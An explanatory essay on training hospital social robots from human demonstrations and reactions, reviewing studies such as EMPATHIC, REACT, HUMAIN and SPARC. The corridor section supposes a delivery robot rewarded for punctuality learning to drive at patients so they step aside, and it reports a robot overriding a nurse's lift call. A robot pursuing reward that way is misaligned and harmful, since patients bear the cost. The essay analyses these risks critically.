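# Training hospital robots on human demonstrations and reactions: the case for and against

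## Social robots in hospitals and how a robot learns to behave

Social robots share space with people and interact with them through speech, gesture and movement. Bartneck and Forlizzi define a social robot as one that acts wholly or partly on its own, communicates with humans, and follows the behavioural norms they expect. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021), a survey of learning methods, starts from this definition. Hospitals use social robots to calm children, answer questions, guide patients and carry small items.

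Engineers can write a robot's social norms as rules, or the robot can learn them from people. It can copy what a person did in the same situation, or use people's reactions to judge whether it behaved well. Both writing rules and learning from people are difficult in hospitals, because nobody has a complete list of the norms and the robot's mistakes affect patients.

### What hospital robots do

*New colleague or gimmick hurdle?* (Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on hospital staff who work with robots, sorts the robots into three groups: social, service and clinical. Social robots, which include robotic pets and video screens on wheels, offer conversation and company. Service robots clean floors and carry food, linen, medicine and blood samples. Clinical robots disinfect rooms or take a direct part in treatment, as the da Vinci surgical system does. A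 surgical robot needs to learn very little social behavior, because a surgeon at a console controls its instruments and the patient is usually unconscious.

A delivery robot may never speak to a patient, but it uses the same corridors and lifts. In a study that the review covers, a nurse at a Norwegian hospital described how a robot's call overrode the lift she was in. She ended up in the basement with a patient from the recovery room and had to wait there until the robot had finished. A person who did that would be reprimanded, so delivery robots belong in this discussion too, at least when they meet people.

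Comforting children is probably the most familiar job for a social robot in a hospital. Pepper, a wheeled humanoid 1.2 metres tall, has worked in the children's ward of Padua's university hospital since September 2016, according to Avvenire's *Robot umanoidi in ospedale* (2026). It plays with children in the minutes before a blood test or an operation. Its software estimates a child's mood from voice and face, and Pepper laughs along if the child is laughing or tries to console a child who is crying. Avvenire reports that the distraction lowers children's anxiety, which reduces the pain they feel and the amount of sedative they need.

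The claim about anxiety has better support than the claim about pain. The opinion article *Can social robots improve the hospital experience of children?* (Buele, Junta-Andagana and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in Turkey with 84 children who had day surgery. An interactive robot reduced the children's anxiety before they got up and moved after the operation, and their parents were more satisfied with the care. Across the wider research, the most consistent effect is on anxiety and distress, but the studies are small and vary too much in design to support a standard protocol.

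Avvenire's *C'è un robot umanoide italiano che lavora già nell'industria e nella sanità* (2026) describes another robot, RoBee, a humanoid from the Italian company Oversonic that accompanies patients to rehabilitation gyms, delivers medicines and passes messages to staff. The article relies heavily on the company's president as a source, and the hospital version is still in trials.

### Alter-Ego and Furhat

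A person out of sight can control much of what a hospital robot does. The Italian Institute of Technology and the University of Pisa built a robot called Alter-Ego, which the Maugeri hospital in Milan is trying on a ward for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The robot stands 1.2 metres tall on two wheels, and its arms have variable stiffness so that they can yield on contact. In remote mode, a clinician wears a visor to see through the robot's cameras, speaks through the robot and moves its hands with a joystick. This remote control by a person is called teleoperation, whether or not the patient knows it is happening.

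Testing on the ward began in April 2026. The Straits Times' *‘Alter-Ego’*, an AFP report from June, described a robot that could bring a bottle of water, guide patients to treatment and collect pain scores through a screen on its chest. An operator still controlled it, but it was due to work autonomously from July.

It is unclear whether it did. Sky TG24's *Health, un robot umanoide per i pazienti con SLA* (2026) reported in August that the trial was continuing and first results showed good acceptance, but gave no figures and did not mention the switch. On 17 November, La Provincia Pavese's *Un robot in ospedale* still described a pilot, by then at Montescano as well as Milan. It listed remote, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes but did not specify which one the robot was using with patients.

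The trial's registration, republished on the website Syfrah, describes a plan for 40 experiments with up to 40 patients, plus professionals. Clinicians would steer the robot through remote visits in a mock home, with some help from its software. The robot would work alone when it carried items, welcomed new patients, gave reminders, asked for pain ratings and listened for words such as "help" and "thirst". The investigators record adverse events and collect ratings of usability, workload and satisfaction. They exclude patients with moderate or severe cognitive impairment, so if the figures eventually show good acceptance, it will be among patients who can understand what the robot is. During the spring months, the robot will also have human judgement behind it, so results from that period will be weak evidence of how well the same patients would accept the robot on its own.

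Furhat is a robotic head, without arms or wheels, that has an animated face projected onto a translucent mask. van 't Klooster, Capasso and colleagues (2026), in *A GPT-reinforced social robot for patient communication*, connected it to a large language model to answer questions about osteoarthritis at Medisch Spectrum Twente, a hospital in the Dutch city of Enschede. When a patient speaks, one service turns the speech into text, the model looks for an answer on websites approved by the rheumatology department, and the head speaks the reply with matching lip movements. The model composes the wording, whereas older robots of this kind recite scripts, but the conversation followed a list of topics that the team had agreed with rheumatologists. A separate function detects the emotion on the patient's face and makes the robot copy it, including anger and disgust.

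In a first laboratory test with 20 volunteers, the robot replied slowly, so the team switched to a faster model and had the head fill the silence by saying it would think about the question. Then 21 patients, aged 43 to 77, and seven professionals tried it in the clinic. On a questionnaire where 0 is neutral and 3 is the top mark, patients gave it an average of 2.13 and professionals 1.89. The professionals' lowest mark, 0.8, was for how exciting the robot was to use. IO+'s *First AI robot clinician is tested on skills in Dutch hospital* (2026) also reports some complaints, including that the robot put too much advice into one sentence and stumbled over medical terms, and that patients did not yet trust it over their practitioners.

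The scores were favorable, but they came from a small group. The study had no control group, so it cannot show that the robot does better than a leaflet or five minutes with a nurse. The questionnaire measured how the conversation felt to patients, not what they remembered a week later.

### What staff report

Nurses, porters and pharmacists are around the robots for longer than most patients are. Rasmussen and colleagues reviewed what hospital employees think of robots, screening 501 papers and keeping 40, nearly all from rich countries. They sorted the findings into seven barriers and seven facilitators. The most common barrier, found in 14 studies, was a lack of knowledge and support. Staff had no scheduled time to practise and often had a poor idea of what the robot was for. Eleven studies found scepticism or resentment, often because staff feared losing work to the machine. In ten, staff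 saw too little benefit, and some reported more errors and a heavier workload. One employee had given up on delegating and said they would do tasks themselves if they wanted them done.

Talking robots brought a worry of their own, that a voice on a shared ward would give away confidential information.

However, 19 studies found that staff warmed to robots that were useful to them, and 13 found that familiarity helped. Several reported that early scepticism faded with use. I think the review's most important result is that six of the seven barriers involve the hospital as an organisation, meaning its routines, roles and buildings.

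 A robot could learn perfect bedside manners and still make a ward worse by taking the lift at the wrong moment.

A newer French survey, *Healthcare professionals’ perspectives on usefulness, acceptability and implementation conditions* (Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. The 148 health workers and students surveyed rated robots as more useful for physical tasks and recreation than for feeding patients or assisting in therapy. They were also keener on robots in healthcare generally than in their own practice. Neither work covers patients’ views, which are known mostly from small trials such as the two above.

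### Three kinds of harm in one doorway

A hospital robot might have to enter a patient's room, deliver a drink and ask about pain. Engineers call a setting safety-critical when a system's mistakes can injure people, and the robot's mistakes here could cause physical, psychological or clinical harm.

Physical harm is the easiest kind of harm to picture. The robot could hit a visitor, startle an unsteady patient into a fall, or catch a drip line as it drives to the bed. Yielding arms like Alter-Ego's soften a collision but don't help when a drip line gets caught round a wheel.

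Psychological harm covers fear, humiliation and deception. The robot may enter while the patient is half undressed. A patient may confide in it without knowing that an operator is listening, or may mistake a sad expression it has copied for sympathy. Attachment is harder to judge. Blavette and colleagues, citing earlier research on dementia care, note that care teams generally see no problem in attachment itself, but sometimes limit or stop a robot's use when it upsets a person's routines or well-being.

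Clinical harm means delayed care, a missed symptom or wrong advice. The Straits Times points out that nurses check on patients while they hand out medicine. A robot that takes over an errand like this can also remove the check, though a neurologist at Maugeri told AFP that no one had considered having Alter-Ego administer pills. Alter-Ego's listening function may also miss a call for help from a patient in real need, because ALS often slurs speech and the software may not recognise the words. The registration describes the function as exploratory.

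Reducing one harm can increase another. A robot that turns back at every closed door won't embarrass anyone or knock them over, but it will leave a thirsty patient without a drink. Some harms are also harder for a robot to detect than others. Its sensors can register a collision, but they receive no signal when a symptom goes unnoticed.

### Writing the rule or learning it

A robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it senses. The policy can be written by hand or learned. Under a hand-written policy, the robot might knock at the door, wait five seconds, announce itself, enter at walking pace and stop a metre from the bed. A nurse can read that rule and object to it before the robot enters any room.

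A hospital robot that follows hand-coded rules needs another rule for each exception, and somebody has to think of each exception in advance. The patient may be deaf, asleep, or behind a curtain with a doctor who is giving bad news. Akalin and Loutfi note that hand-coded rules make social robots in general predictable, but take a lot of labour and are hard to write for complex interactions.

Behaviour cloning gets the policy from examples instead. A nurse steers the robot into several hundred rooms by teleoperation, and each entry is a demonstration, an example of the action the robot should take. At every moment i the system records the situation s_i that the sensors registered and the action a_i that the nurse chose. Training then adjusts the policy π to make the total error as small as possible:

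Σ L(π(s_i), a_i)

Here L measures how far the policy's choice is from the nurse's. If the nurse waited whenever the curtain was closed, the robot will tend to wait too, even though no one wrote a rule about curtains. But the sum includes only the nurse's actions, not the patient's reactions, so if she walked straight in on busy mornings, the robot learns to do that too, even if the patient minded.

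Reinforcement learning needs no example of the right action. The robot tries something, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. The standard formulation has five parts: the possible situations, the possible actions, the probability that an action in one situation leads to another, the reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The robot tries to maximise the expected value of

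r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

An invented example shows how much the robot's behavior depends on the designer's choice of γ. Suppose the robot earns 1 for a quick delivery if it walks straight in, then −2 when the patient protests. If it waits, it earns 0 and then 1. With γ at 0.9, walking in is worth −0.8 and waiting 0.9, so the robot waits. With γ at 0.3, walking in is worth 0.4 and waiting 0.3, so the robot walks in, although the patient would be just as annoyed.

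The reward can come from a completed task, a button press or a patient's expression. A robot can read a face without learning from it, as Furhat does when it mirrors an emotion in the moment. A robot that learned from faces would act differently with the next patient because an earlier one had frowned.

Reinforcement learning also requires the robot to try actions with unknown results. Under one common scheme, called epsilon-greedy, it usually takes the action it currently rates best, but with probability ε it takes a random one. If ε is 0.05 and the robot makes one such choice at each of 200 doors a day, it makes about ten random choices daily, some of them in rooms where a bad choice means a patient falls or is humiliated. Researchers can move the trial and error into a simulator, as Akalin and Loutfi report most studies of this kind do. Somebody then has to program the simulated patients,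 and human behaviour is among the hardest things to model.

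## Demonstrations and reactions teach different things

Many people in a hospital already know how to behave on a ward, and a robot can learn from recordings of them in three ways. A person can steer the robot through its own job, engineers can record people dealing with one another, or people can respond to the robot as it works. Each arrangement produces a recording of human behaviour, but training also needs a label, which is the answer it pushes the policy towards. The label comes from a different source in each arrangement, so two robots can learn opposite habits from recordings that look much the same.

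A demonstration gives a robot the action it should have taken, whereas a rating only evaluates what it did. The usual vocabulary obscures this difference. Candon (2025), in *Towards Better Robot Learners*, divides human feedback into explicit and implicit, and groups demonstrations with ratings and preferences as explicit. That grouping is reasonable if the question is whether the person meant to teach.

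### Steering the robot

The nurse in the earlier example of behaviour cloning was giving demonstrations, and the label was the command she sent at each moment.

*Autonomous Human-Robot Interaction via Operator Imitation* (2025) applies this to social behaviour. An operator controls a robot while it interacts with a participant in a motion capture studio, and the system records the positions of the robot and the participant along with the operator's commands. The behaviours include following a person, expressing a mood and starting a pre-set routine.

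The main advantage of recording demonstrations by operating the robot is that the robot can carry out every command in the data. A nurse who walks up to a bed turns her shoulders, lowers her voice and rests a hand on the rail. A robot with wheels and a screen can do almost none of that, so the operator has to find out what works with the robot's body. One drawback is that an hour of data takes an hour of somebody's time. Another is that an operator standing in the room may stop the robot for a reason its sensors didn't register, such as a quiet "not now" from behind the curtain. The data then includes an example of stopping without the cause.

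### Recording people with one another

Researchers can collect examples of people serving, greeting and avoiding each other without operating a robot. In *Data-Driven HRI*, Liu, Glas and colleagues (2016) used sensor recordings of human interactions to train a robot to play the clerk in a simple camera shop. Their software grouped similar utterances and movements into a limited set of typical actions, and identified how people positioned themselves relative to each other. The label for each training example was the human clerk's next action.

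To choose an action, the robot used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that gives each possible action a a score based on the observed features x_1, x_2 and so on:

P(a) × P(x_1 | a) × P(x_2 | a) × …

The first term is how common the action was in the recordings, and each later term is how often that feature appeared when the clerk took that action. The robot picks the action with the highest score. If the clerk usually gave a price to customers who stood at a certain camera and said something containing "how much", the robot gives the price. The robot chose the correct behaviour more often than the speech recogniser got the words right, presumably because a customer's position helps when the recogniser garbles the words.

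In an article on Robohub, the researchers described this as completely hands-off, with no designer or programmer needed. That slightly overstates it, because somebody still decided what the sensors should measure and that the robot should copy the clerk, not the customer. The learned robot was also passive. *Learning proactive behavior for interactive social robots*, a later paper on the same problem, notes that such techniques only let a robot respond to interactions a human starts, and proposes a way for it to learn to start them too. A robot that collects pain scores would need to start the interaction, since patients don't usually volunteer a number from 0 to 10.

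A harder problem is that robots fail in ways that people don't. Ravishankar, Doering and Kanda point out in *Analysis of Robot Errors in Social Imitation Learning* that these errors never occur in human-human recordings, so the robot has no recovery to imitate. A robot might mishear "water" five times in a row. A nurse who mishears it asks again and understands on the second try, so no recording of nurses shows a patient making a fifth attempt.

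A robot can also learn from both kinds of example together. In *Imitating by generating*, Bütepage (2019) recorded pairs of people doing a handshake, a wave and two sorts of fist bump, and combined these recordings with data from a robot whose arm a person had guided through the movements. The recordings of people show how partners time their movements to each other, and the robot data provides movements that the robot's joints can make.

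### Watching people respond to the robot

When a person responds to a robot, engineers can record the robot's behaviour along with the person's face, posture, voice and timing. The recording contains neither a correct action nor a score, so somebody must provide a rule, written or learned, that turns a reaction such as a frown into a number. Reinforcement learning can then use that number as a reward.

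Most of the difficulty is in that rule. A mistake in it won't show up during training, because the robot's reward will rise just as much under a bad rule as a good one.

### A patient with a drip stand steps back

A patient holding a drip stand in a corridor might step back when a delivery robot approaches. There are at least four ways to use this moment as training data.

An engineer could treat the patient's step back as a demonstration of yielding. Behaviour cloning would then pair the situation "someone is coming towards me in a narrow space" with the label "move back", producing a robot that retreats whenever a person approaches. This is courteous, but on a busy morning the robot may never reach the end of the corridor. The patient also probably didn't intend the step as a demonstration.

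The other three readings treat the step as a reaction, and some invented numbers show how much they differ. Suppose the robot can either keep approaching or stop two metres away. It earns 0.5 for keeping to schedule if it keeps approaching, and 0 if it stops.

If the step back is a complaint that the robot came too close, the engineer deducts 1. Carrying on is now worth −0.5 and stopping is worth 0, so the robot learns to stop. If the step back counts as a success because the path is now clear, the engineer adds 1. Carrying on is then worth 1.5, and the robot learns to drive at patients to get through a corridor. If the patient moved only because the drip line was pulling, the engineer adds nothing, carrying on is still worth 0.5, and the robot behaves as it did before.

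So a person's step back can produce a robot that retreats, one that stops, one that approaches people to clear its way, or one that hasn't changed. Treating the step back as a success is the most worrying interpretation, because no one has to choose it deliberately. If a robot is rewarded for on-time delivery, a cleared corridor will increase its reward.

More footage of patients stepping back wouldn't settle which interpretation is right, but other evidence might. If the patient began to move before the robot came round the corner, the robot wasn't the cause. A word or a button press from the patient would also help.

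The same scene is easier to use if a human is in the robot's place. Suppose a nurse with a trolley approaches and the patient steps back. If the robot is trained to copy the nurse, the label is what she did next, perhaps stopping and saying "stay there, I'll go round". If an operator is steering the robot and stops it when the patient moves, the label is "stop". In both cases a person who could see the patient has already decided what the step back meant, so the engineers don't have to. They do rely on that person's judgement, though, including any decisions made in a hurry.

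### EMPATHIC: from faces to rewards

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to learn the rule from data. Earlier researchers had trained software with facial expressions, but they told people to teach with their faces or also asked for deliberate feedback. Cui and colleagues believed theirs was the first system to learn from people who had not been told to teach or react.

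They solved the labelling problem by starting with a task where the right reward was already known. They built a simple computer game called Robotaxi, in which a bus moves around an eight-by-eight grid. It gains 6 points for picking up a passenger, loses 1 for hitting a roadblock and loses 5 for hitting a parked car. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students and with an average age of 20, each watched three rounds.

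To make the viewers care, the researchers gave them $12 in poker chips, charged them $4 to lease a taxi for each round, and paid or fined them a dollar per point. Viewers chose which taxi to lease, but the choice changed only its appearance. The researchers deliberately made the taxi play badly. It sometimes chased roadblocks or parked cars, or changed its plan halfway. The researchers told viewers only that they were recording viewers' reactions for research.

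Every stretch of video therefore had a label. If the bus hit a parked car, the label for the face around that moment was −5.

Before training anything, the six authors tried to rank the game's three objects by value themselves. They watched the recorded faces beside a version of the game in which coloured masks hid what each object was. They scored their rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guessing. They averaged 0.21. Only one, who scored 0.57, clearly beat chance, and another did worse than chance. That attentive humans did this badly suggests the signal in a face is weak, or at least hard to read.

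A face-analysis program called OpenFace measured facial muscle movements and head position in each frame. A further calculation detected nods and head shakes from how fast the head position changed. A neural network then used a few seconds of these measurements to estimate the probability of each of the three rewards. It needed several seconds because people's reactions tended to start anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event, when they saw it coming, to 3.6 seconds after it.

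The network was deliberately given only the face and no information about the game, because a rule that depends on buses and roadblocks is useless for any other task.

In the hand-marked videos, smiles made up a large share of all the gestures but had no strong link with good or bad events, which should concern anyone who plans to reward a hospital robot for smiles. Frowns and nods were more closely linked to events. It was also hard to tell from single gestures whether the bus had lost 1 point or 5, roughly the difference between a nuisance and an accident.

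The researchers then ran three tests. In the first, they held back one round from each of the 17 viewers and trained the network on other rounds from the same people. The network ranked the objects in the held-back rounds better than chance (p = 0.0024, or 0.0207 without the extra hand-marked gestures in training).

The second test used the mapping to improve behaviour, live and with ten new people. Three values can belong to three objects in six ways, and the bus began by treating all six as equally likely. After each event it updated the probability of each ranking m from the face x and the possible reward event q:

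P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) P(m)

As a made-up example, suppose the bus picks up a passenger and the network reads the viewer's face as 50% likely to mean +6, 30% likely to mean −1 and 20% likely to mean −5. Two of the six rankings give passengers the +6, and their combined probability rises from 33% to 50%. A second identical reaction raises it to about 66%. The bus always plays according to whichever ranking is currently most probable.

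Nine of the ten sessions did better than a random policy by the paper's main count, and eight did significantly better by the count in its appendix. In seven, the most probable rankings at the end were ones that lead to the best play, but the bus had settled on them with much confidence in only three. The sessions took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the participants were the researchers' friends, unpaid and watching at home. The researchers suspect that these conditions made the results worse.

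Still, the bus started out able to play well under any of the six rankings and only had to identify the true one. A hospital robot's task is harder because nobody can reduce good conduct to six possible versions for it to choose from.

The third test applied the network to a second task. Fourteen of the original viewers watched a robot arm sort objects, earning $2 for each can it put in the recycling bin and losing $1 for each wrong item. The network, adapted to give a simple positive or negative score, ranked eight pre-programmed movements by the viewers' average reaction. Its ranking matched the true one fairly well, with a τ of 0.70. But the training data had included these viewers' faces, so the test does not show that the mapping works for a new person and a new task at once. The arm also never learned anything from the viewers.

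However, the team's models could not predict how good each individual action was, as opposed to which event had occurred. The models for individual actions fitted their training data but did no better on new data than a constant guess. Much of what a hospital robot does, such as approaching a little too fast, involves no distinct event like a crash or picking up a passenger. The viewers also sat in a quiet room with nothing else to look at and had a financial stake in the outcome, whereas a patient may be thinking about a biopsy instead of the robot. Even a perfect reading of the patient's face would show only whether the patient was pleased, not whether they were better off.

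Cui and colleagues warn that someone in a hospital who knows that a robot adapts to reactions could pull faces to manipulate it. The robot, which has to get through busy walkways without disruption, would then behave badly towards everyone else.

### Reactions fade, and some have another cause

The EMPATHIC viewers never worked with the robot and weren't asked to judge it during the task. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) provides two sets of recordings in which people did both. In one, 72 people played six rounds of the video game Space Invaders with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and rated its play with key presses. In the other, a tabletop robot called Shutter told jokes to 40 people, asked them to smile and took their picture, and they rated how well it did. Both sets pair people's facial movements with their deliberate ratings of the robot, so other researchers can compare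 the two.

The recordings also show that people's faces became less expressive over time. In the game, the robot sometimes crossed to the player's side of the screen to help. Players' faces moved more during these visits in rounds three and four than in rounds five and six. The robot changed its strategy after round four, which may explain part of the drop. But players also responded more strongly to the first visit of round three than to the last visit of round four, and the robot used the same strategy in both rounds. With the photographer, expressiveness fell slightly over the session, although it rose within each short series of actions before a photo.

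The patient with the drip stand may flinch at the robot on Monday but only glance at it by Friday. Training that counts flinches as complaints would then score the robot's approach as improved, even if the robot comes just as close as before and the patient has given up objecting.

A strong reaction can mislead too. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon describes a clip from an earlier online version of the game in which a player looks confused and upset because an alien has just destroyed their ship for the first time. The robot had nothing to do with it, but the reaction could easily be read as a judgement of the robot. A hospital patient might likewise wince near a robot because a drip line pulls. Candon had planned to work only on implicit feedback, but found it too hard to use alone and began combining it with explicit feedback.

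### Detecting errors from bystanders' faces

A more modest goal is to detect from a face that something has gone wrong. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people ten short videos of robots failing, ten of humans failing and ten in which nothing went wrong. The failures were fairly obvious, such as a robot falling over while playing football. Participants wore a neckband with two infrared cameras that filmed the chin and cheeks from below, and software reconstructed the whole face from this footage. The researchers excluded five people because of problems such as large earrings or badly adjusted cameras, which left 25.

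The label here was the type of video. A face recorded after the moment of failure counted as "error", and one recorded during a control video counted as "neutral". For people whose faces weren't in the training data, the best model, which used the neckband, was right 65.8% of the time, compared with 60.6% for a model that used an ordinary webcam and OpenFace. About 58% of the recorded frames were neutral, so a program that always predicted "neutral" would be right about as often. The neckband model beats that baseline by about eight percentage points, and the webcam model beats it by fewer than three.

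A model scored 84.7% when the researchers trained it on a random 5% of one person's data and tested it on the rest. Because the split was random, a test frame may come a fraction of a second after a training frame, from the same video and with nearly the same facial expression. The result shows that a little personal data helps the model with that person's reactions to those 30 videos, but not that the model would detect a new mistake next week.

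The study used no live robot and no policy. A detector like this could signal that a bystander has probably seen an error, but not what the error was or what the robot should do instead, so it seems better suited to making a robot pause and call staff than to training it. Even then, at 65.8% it would raise many false alarms.

### Combining actions with button presses

Candon has since tested the combined approach with Zhang, who also worked on EMPATHIC, and other colleagues. In their study, *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), a robot arm passes ingredients to a person who assembles a pizza. The person gives explicit feedback by pressing one of two buttons, for acceptable or unacceptable. The system gets implicit feedback from what the person does with the pizza, not from their face.

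The idea is that people's own actions give away how they would like the whole job done. Someone who always puts the cheese on before the sauce would probably like the robot to pass the cheese first. In the model, the reward for any action a in situation s is

R(s, a) = R_goal(s, a) + c w·φ(s, a)

R_goal measures progress towards the finished pizza, φ lists eight features a person might care about, covering the order of ingredients and how crowded the table is, w holds the weight of each feature, and c sets how much preferences count relative to progress. Only w is unknown. The method assumes that a person picks an action with a probability proportional to exp(βR), where β measures how reliably people choose what suits them. If two options' rewards differ by 1, a person picks the better one 52% of the time when β is 0.1, 73% when β is 1, and almost always when β is 10. The robot then looks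 for the weights that make the observed actions and button presses most likely.

In simulation, learning from both actions and button presses was clearly more accurate than learning from either alone. After ten pizzas, the average distance between the estimated and true weights was 0.15 with both, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.25 with buttons alone. But the simulated person pressed a button at every step and never pressed the wrong one.

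Then 21 people, most of them students, made three pizzas each. The errors were far larger, at 0.85 with both sources, 0.91 with actions alone and 1.01 with buttons alone. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the authors advise caution. A more practical measure is how often the robot's choices would have conflicted with the person's preferences, which was 33% with actions alone, 36% with both sources and 47% with buttons alone.

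The system estimates each new person's preferences from scratch, after a practice pizza that sets β for that person. Participants chose their preference from a short list, and the experimenter checked that they had understood it. The researchers ran all the learning on the recordings afterwards, so nobody worked with a robot that had adapted to them.

In the corridor, this method would treat the patient's step back as a preference for more space, and the robot would keep its distance. Treating the step as a complaint gives the same result, which may well be correct. But the method assumes that the patient chose to step back over other available actions. A patient on a short drip line, with a wall on one side and a robot coming, has few alternatives, so the step reveals little about their preferences.

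### HUMAIN learns from the driver

Song, Le and colleagues (2026) used behaviour cloning to train *HUMAIN* (Human-Aware Implicit Social Robot Navigation). The model takes pedestrians' posture and facing direction as inputs, and the training label is the path that a remote operator drove. Pedestrians' behaviour is therefore part of the situation the model responds to, and isn't used as feedback on the robot's actions.

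Song and colleagues used about 12,000 samples from SCAND, a collection of recordings in which operators steered robots politely among people. They first trained a large "teacher" model to predict the operator's next three seconds of driving from camera images and the body joints, positions and facing directions of up to ten people. They then trained a smaller "student" model, which received only images and the destination, to predict the same path and match the teacher's internal summary of the scene. This might let a robot without the computing power to track skeletons still use some of the information they provide.

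The researchers tested the student on about 2,000 samples they had collected with a different robot, so the pedestrians were presumably new as well. Its predicted path was on average 58 centimetres from the one the operator drove, compared with 75 for the best competing system. Some of this advantage had little to do with people, because HUMAIN received its destination as coordinates, while the vision-only competitors received a picture of it, which is less precise.

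Body language contributed very little. When the teacher trained without skeleton data, the student's average error rose from 57.8 to 58.5 centimetres, while its heading error fell slightly. Images alone seem to provide most of the information the student can use.

Of the systems in this section, HUMAIN has the largest test outside its training data, partly because its task is easier. It never has to infer why someone stepped back. If operators usually stopped when a patient with a drip stand moved away, the robot will tend to stop.

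The team also drove a real robot towards people from the front, across its path and diagonally. It gave way sensibly, but they say it isn't ready for unrestricted use and still has trouble with crowds, blocked views and unexpected behaviour. They add that the recorded paths may reflect the operators' own preferences. The score has the same weakness, since it only measures how closely the robot's path matches the operator's. A robot that exactly copies an operator who drove too close to a pedestrian gets a perfect score.

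## The argument for learning from people in hospitals

A robot that copies its operator perfectly is only as good as the operator, so a hospital needs some reason to train one instead of writing its rules by hand. The argument for training has four premises:

1. Nobody can write down everything that counts as good conduct on a ward.
2. People on the ward show good conduct in what they do.
3. A robot can learn that conduct from what they show.
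4. The resulting robot serves patients better than a scripted one would.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. The last premise has the least evidence, and it is the only one that concerns a benefit to patients.

### Rules that an expert could not write

The clearest example of written rules not being enough comes from a gym. In *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert for Real World Socially Assistive Robot*, Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2020) turned the humanoid robot Pepper into a running coach for Couch to 5km, a British National Health Service programme that takes beginners from short runs to 30 minutes of running in nine weeks. The robot stood by a treadmill, told the runner when to run and walk, and added encouragement, jokes and comments on pace.

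A fitness instructor spent 12.5 hours designing the robot with the researchers and also helped them write a rule-based version for comparison. He could not write rules for some of the robot's actions, including telling a joke and telling the runner to speed up. He could find no condition that held for all runners for some actions, and he thought others were too risky, because a badly timed joke could spoil the session and a wrong "speed up" could be unsafe. When he controlled the robot from a tablet, he could look at the runner and decide each time.

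Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, faced a similar problem on a labour ward, where the resource nurse assigns each patient a nurse and a room. The researchers wrote this job as an optimisation problem. The constraints were manageable, since a nurse can usually care for at most two patients and two patients can't share a room. But they did not know the objective, the quantity that a good resource nurse tries to minimise. Citing earlier research, they note that experts are good at listing the factors they consider but much worse at explaining how they weigh them.

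Both cases show that written rules are incomplete, but an incomplete set may be good enough for a robot with a narrow job. *Acquiring Social Interaction Behaviours for Telepresence Robots via Deep Learning from Demonstration* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2017) calls coding social behaviour by hand prohibitively difficult because social norms are hard to quantify. Yet the paper compares its learned policy with a hard-coded controller, so it was possible to write one for the two tasks it studied.

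The instructor's caution about "speed up" is also a problem for the argument. The learned version of the coach could give that instruction, and if an expert can't state when it is safe, that is a reason to hesitate before letting a robot give it at all.

### Good conduct and bad habits in the same recording

Hospital staff know a great deal that no manual contains, and much of it is visible in what they do. Gombolay and colleagues point out that a resource nurse can cope only because the other nurses understand their patients' needs and take on some tasks without being told. Winkle and colleagues cite earlier interviews with therapists, who deliberately adapted their style to each patient to get them to do their exercises. The gym instructor did this too, and wrote in his private notes that one runner started far too fast and another needed pushing to keep her interested.

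But a recording of a ward also includes the staff's bad habits. A physician who tried the labour-ward robot said that in some hospitals junior nurses got the next patient, while senior nurses could have one patient instead of two. She hoped the robot would spread the work more evenly. If engineers trained a robot on those hospitals' decisions and included seniority among its inputs, it would learn to favour the senior nurses.

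Some good conduct also leaves little to record. When a nurse looks through a door, sees that a patient is crying, and decides to come back later, the sensors register only a nurse walking down a corridor.

Another problem is that some behavior works because of who is doing it. The therapists in the earlier research relied on their credibility and their relationship with the patient. A robot can copy a physiotherapist's teasing without having either, and the patient may find it rude.

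### Teaching a robot while it works

People can display good conduct without teaching it, but learning only by watching is slow. The World Economic Forum's *When AI gets a body* (2025) gives the example of young chimpanzees, which take years to learn to crack nuts with a stone because the adults never actively show them how. The article recommends that people teach robots on purpose, as they teach children.

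In a method called SPARC (supervised progressively autonomous robot competencies), a human teacher at first selects every action on a tablet and the robot carries it out. The robot learns from each choice and soon starts suggesting actions. The teacher can accept a suggestion, refuse it or pick something else, and if she does nothing, the robot goes ahead after a short delay. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, which relies on trial and error, SPARC lets the teacher stop a bad action before the robot carries it out.

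To choose a suggestion, the software looks up the most similar past example of each action a and calculates

score(a) = similarity × reward

Similarity is 1 if the past situation was identical to the present one and lower otherwise. The reward is 1 if the teacher chose or accepted the action then, and −1 if she refused it. Suppose the closest example of "congratulate" has a similarity of 0.9 and the teacher chose it, so it scores 0.9. The closest example of "repeat the rules" has a similarity of 0.95, but she refused it, so it scores −0.95. The robot suggests congratulating, as long as 0.9 is above a threshold that the software adjusts as examples accumulate.

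The teacher also marks which parts of the situation her choice depended on, and the software ignores the rest. This is one reason the method can work with few examples. A patient who frowns at a robot does not mark which parts of the situation prompted the frown.

*Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of SPARC in two primary schools in Plymouth. Seventy-five children aged eight to ten played a touchscreen game about food chains, in which they kept animals alive by moving them to food. A small Nao robot could take any of 655 actions, from congratulating the child to sliding a mouse towards wheat. For 25 of the children, a psychology PhD student supervised the robot while it learned. Another 25 played with the trained robot without supervision, and the last 25 played with a robot that gave instructions at the start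 and no help afterwards.

After little more than three hours of teaching, the robot had learned a good deal from the student. When it acted on its own, it waited about as long as she had after a child fed an animal before taking each type of action, although it used some types much more or less often than she did. Children who played with either active robot found more of the correct animal-food pairs during the game than children who played with the passive one.

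The children did not learn more, though. The researchers tested them before and after the game and calculated the fraction of the missing knowledge each child had gained. The average was 0.11 with the supervised robot, 0.14 with the robot working alone, and 0.12 with the robot that gave no help. They found no meaningful difference between these averages. They also left children with special educational needs out of the data, although those children played with the robot. A hospital robot, by contrast, would have to cope with patients who are confused, deaf or in pain.

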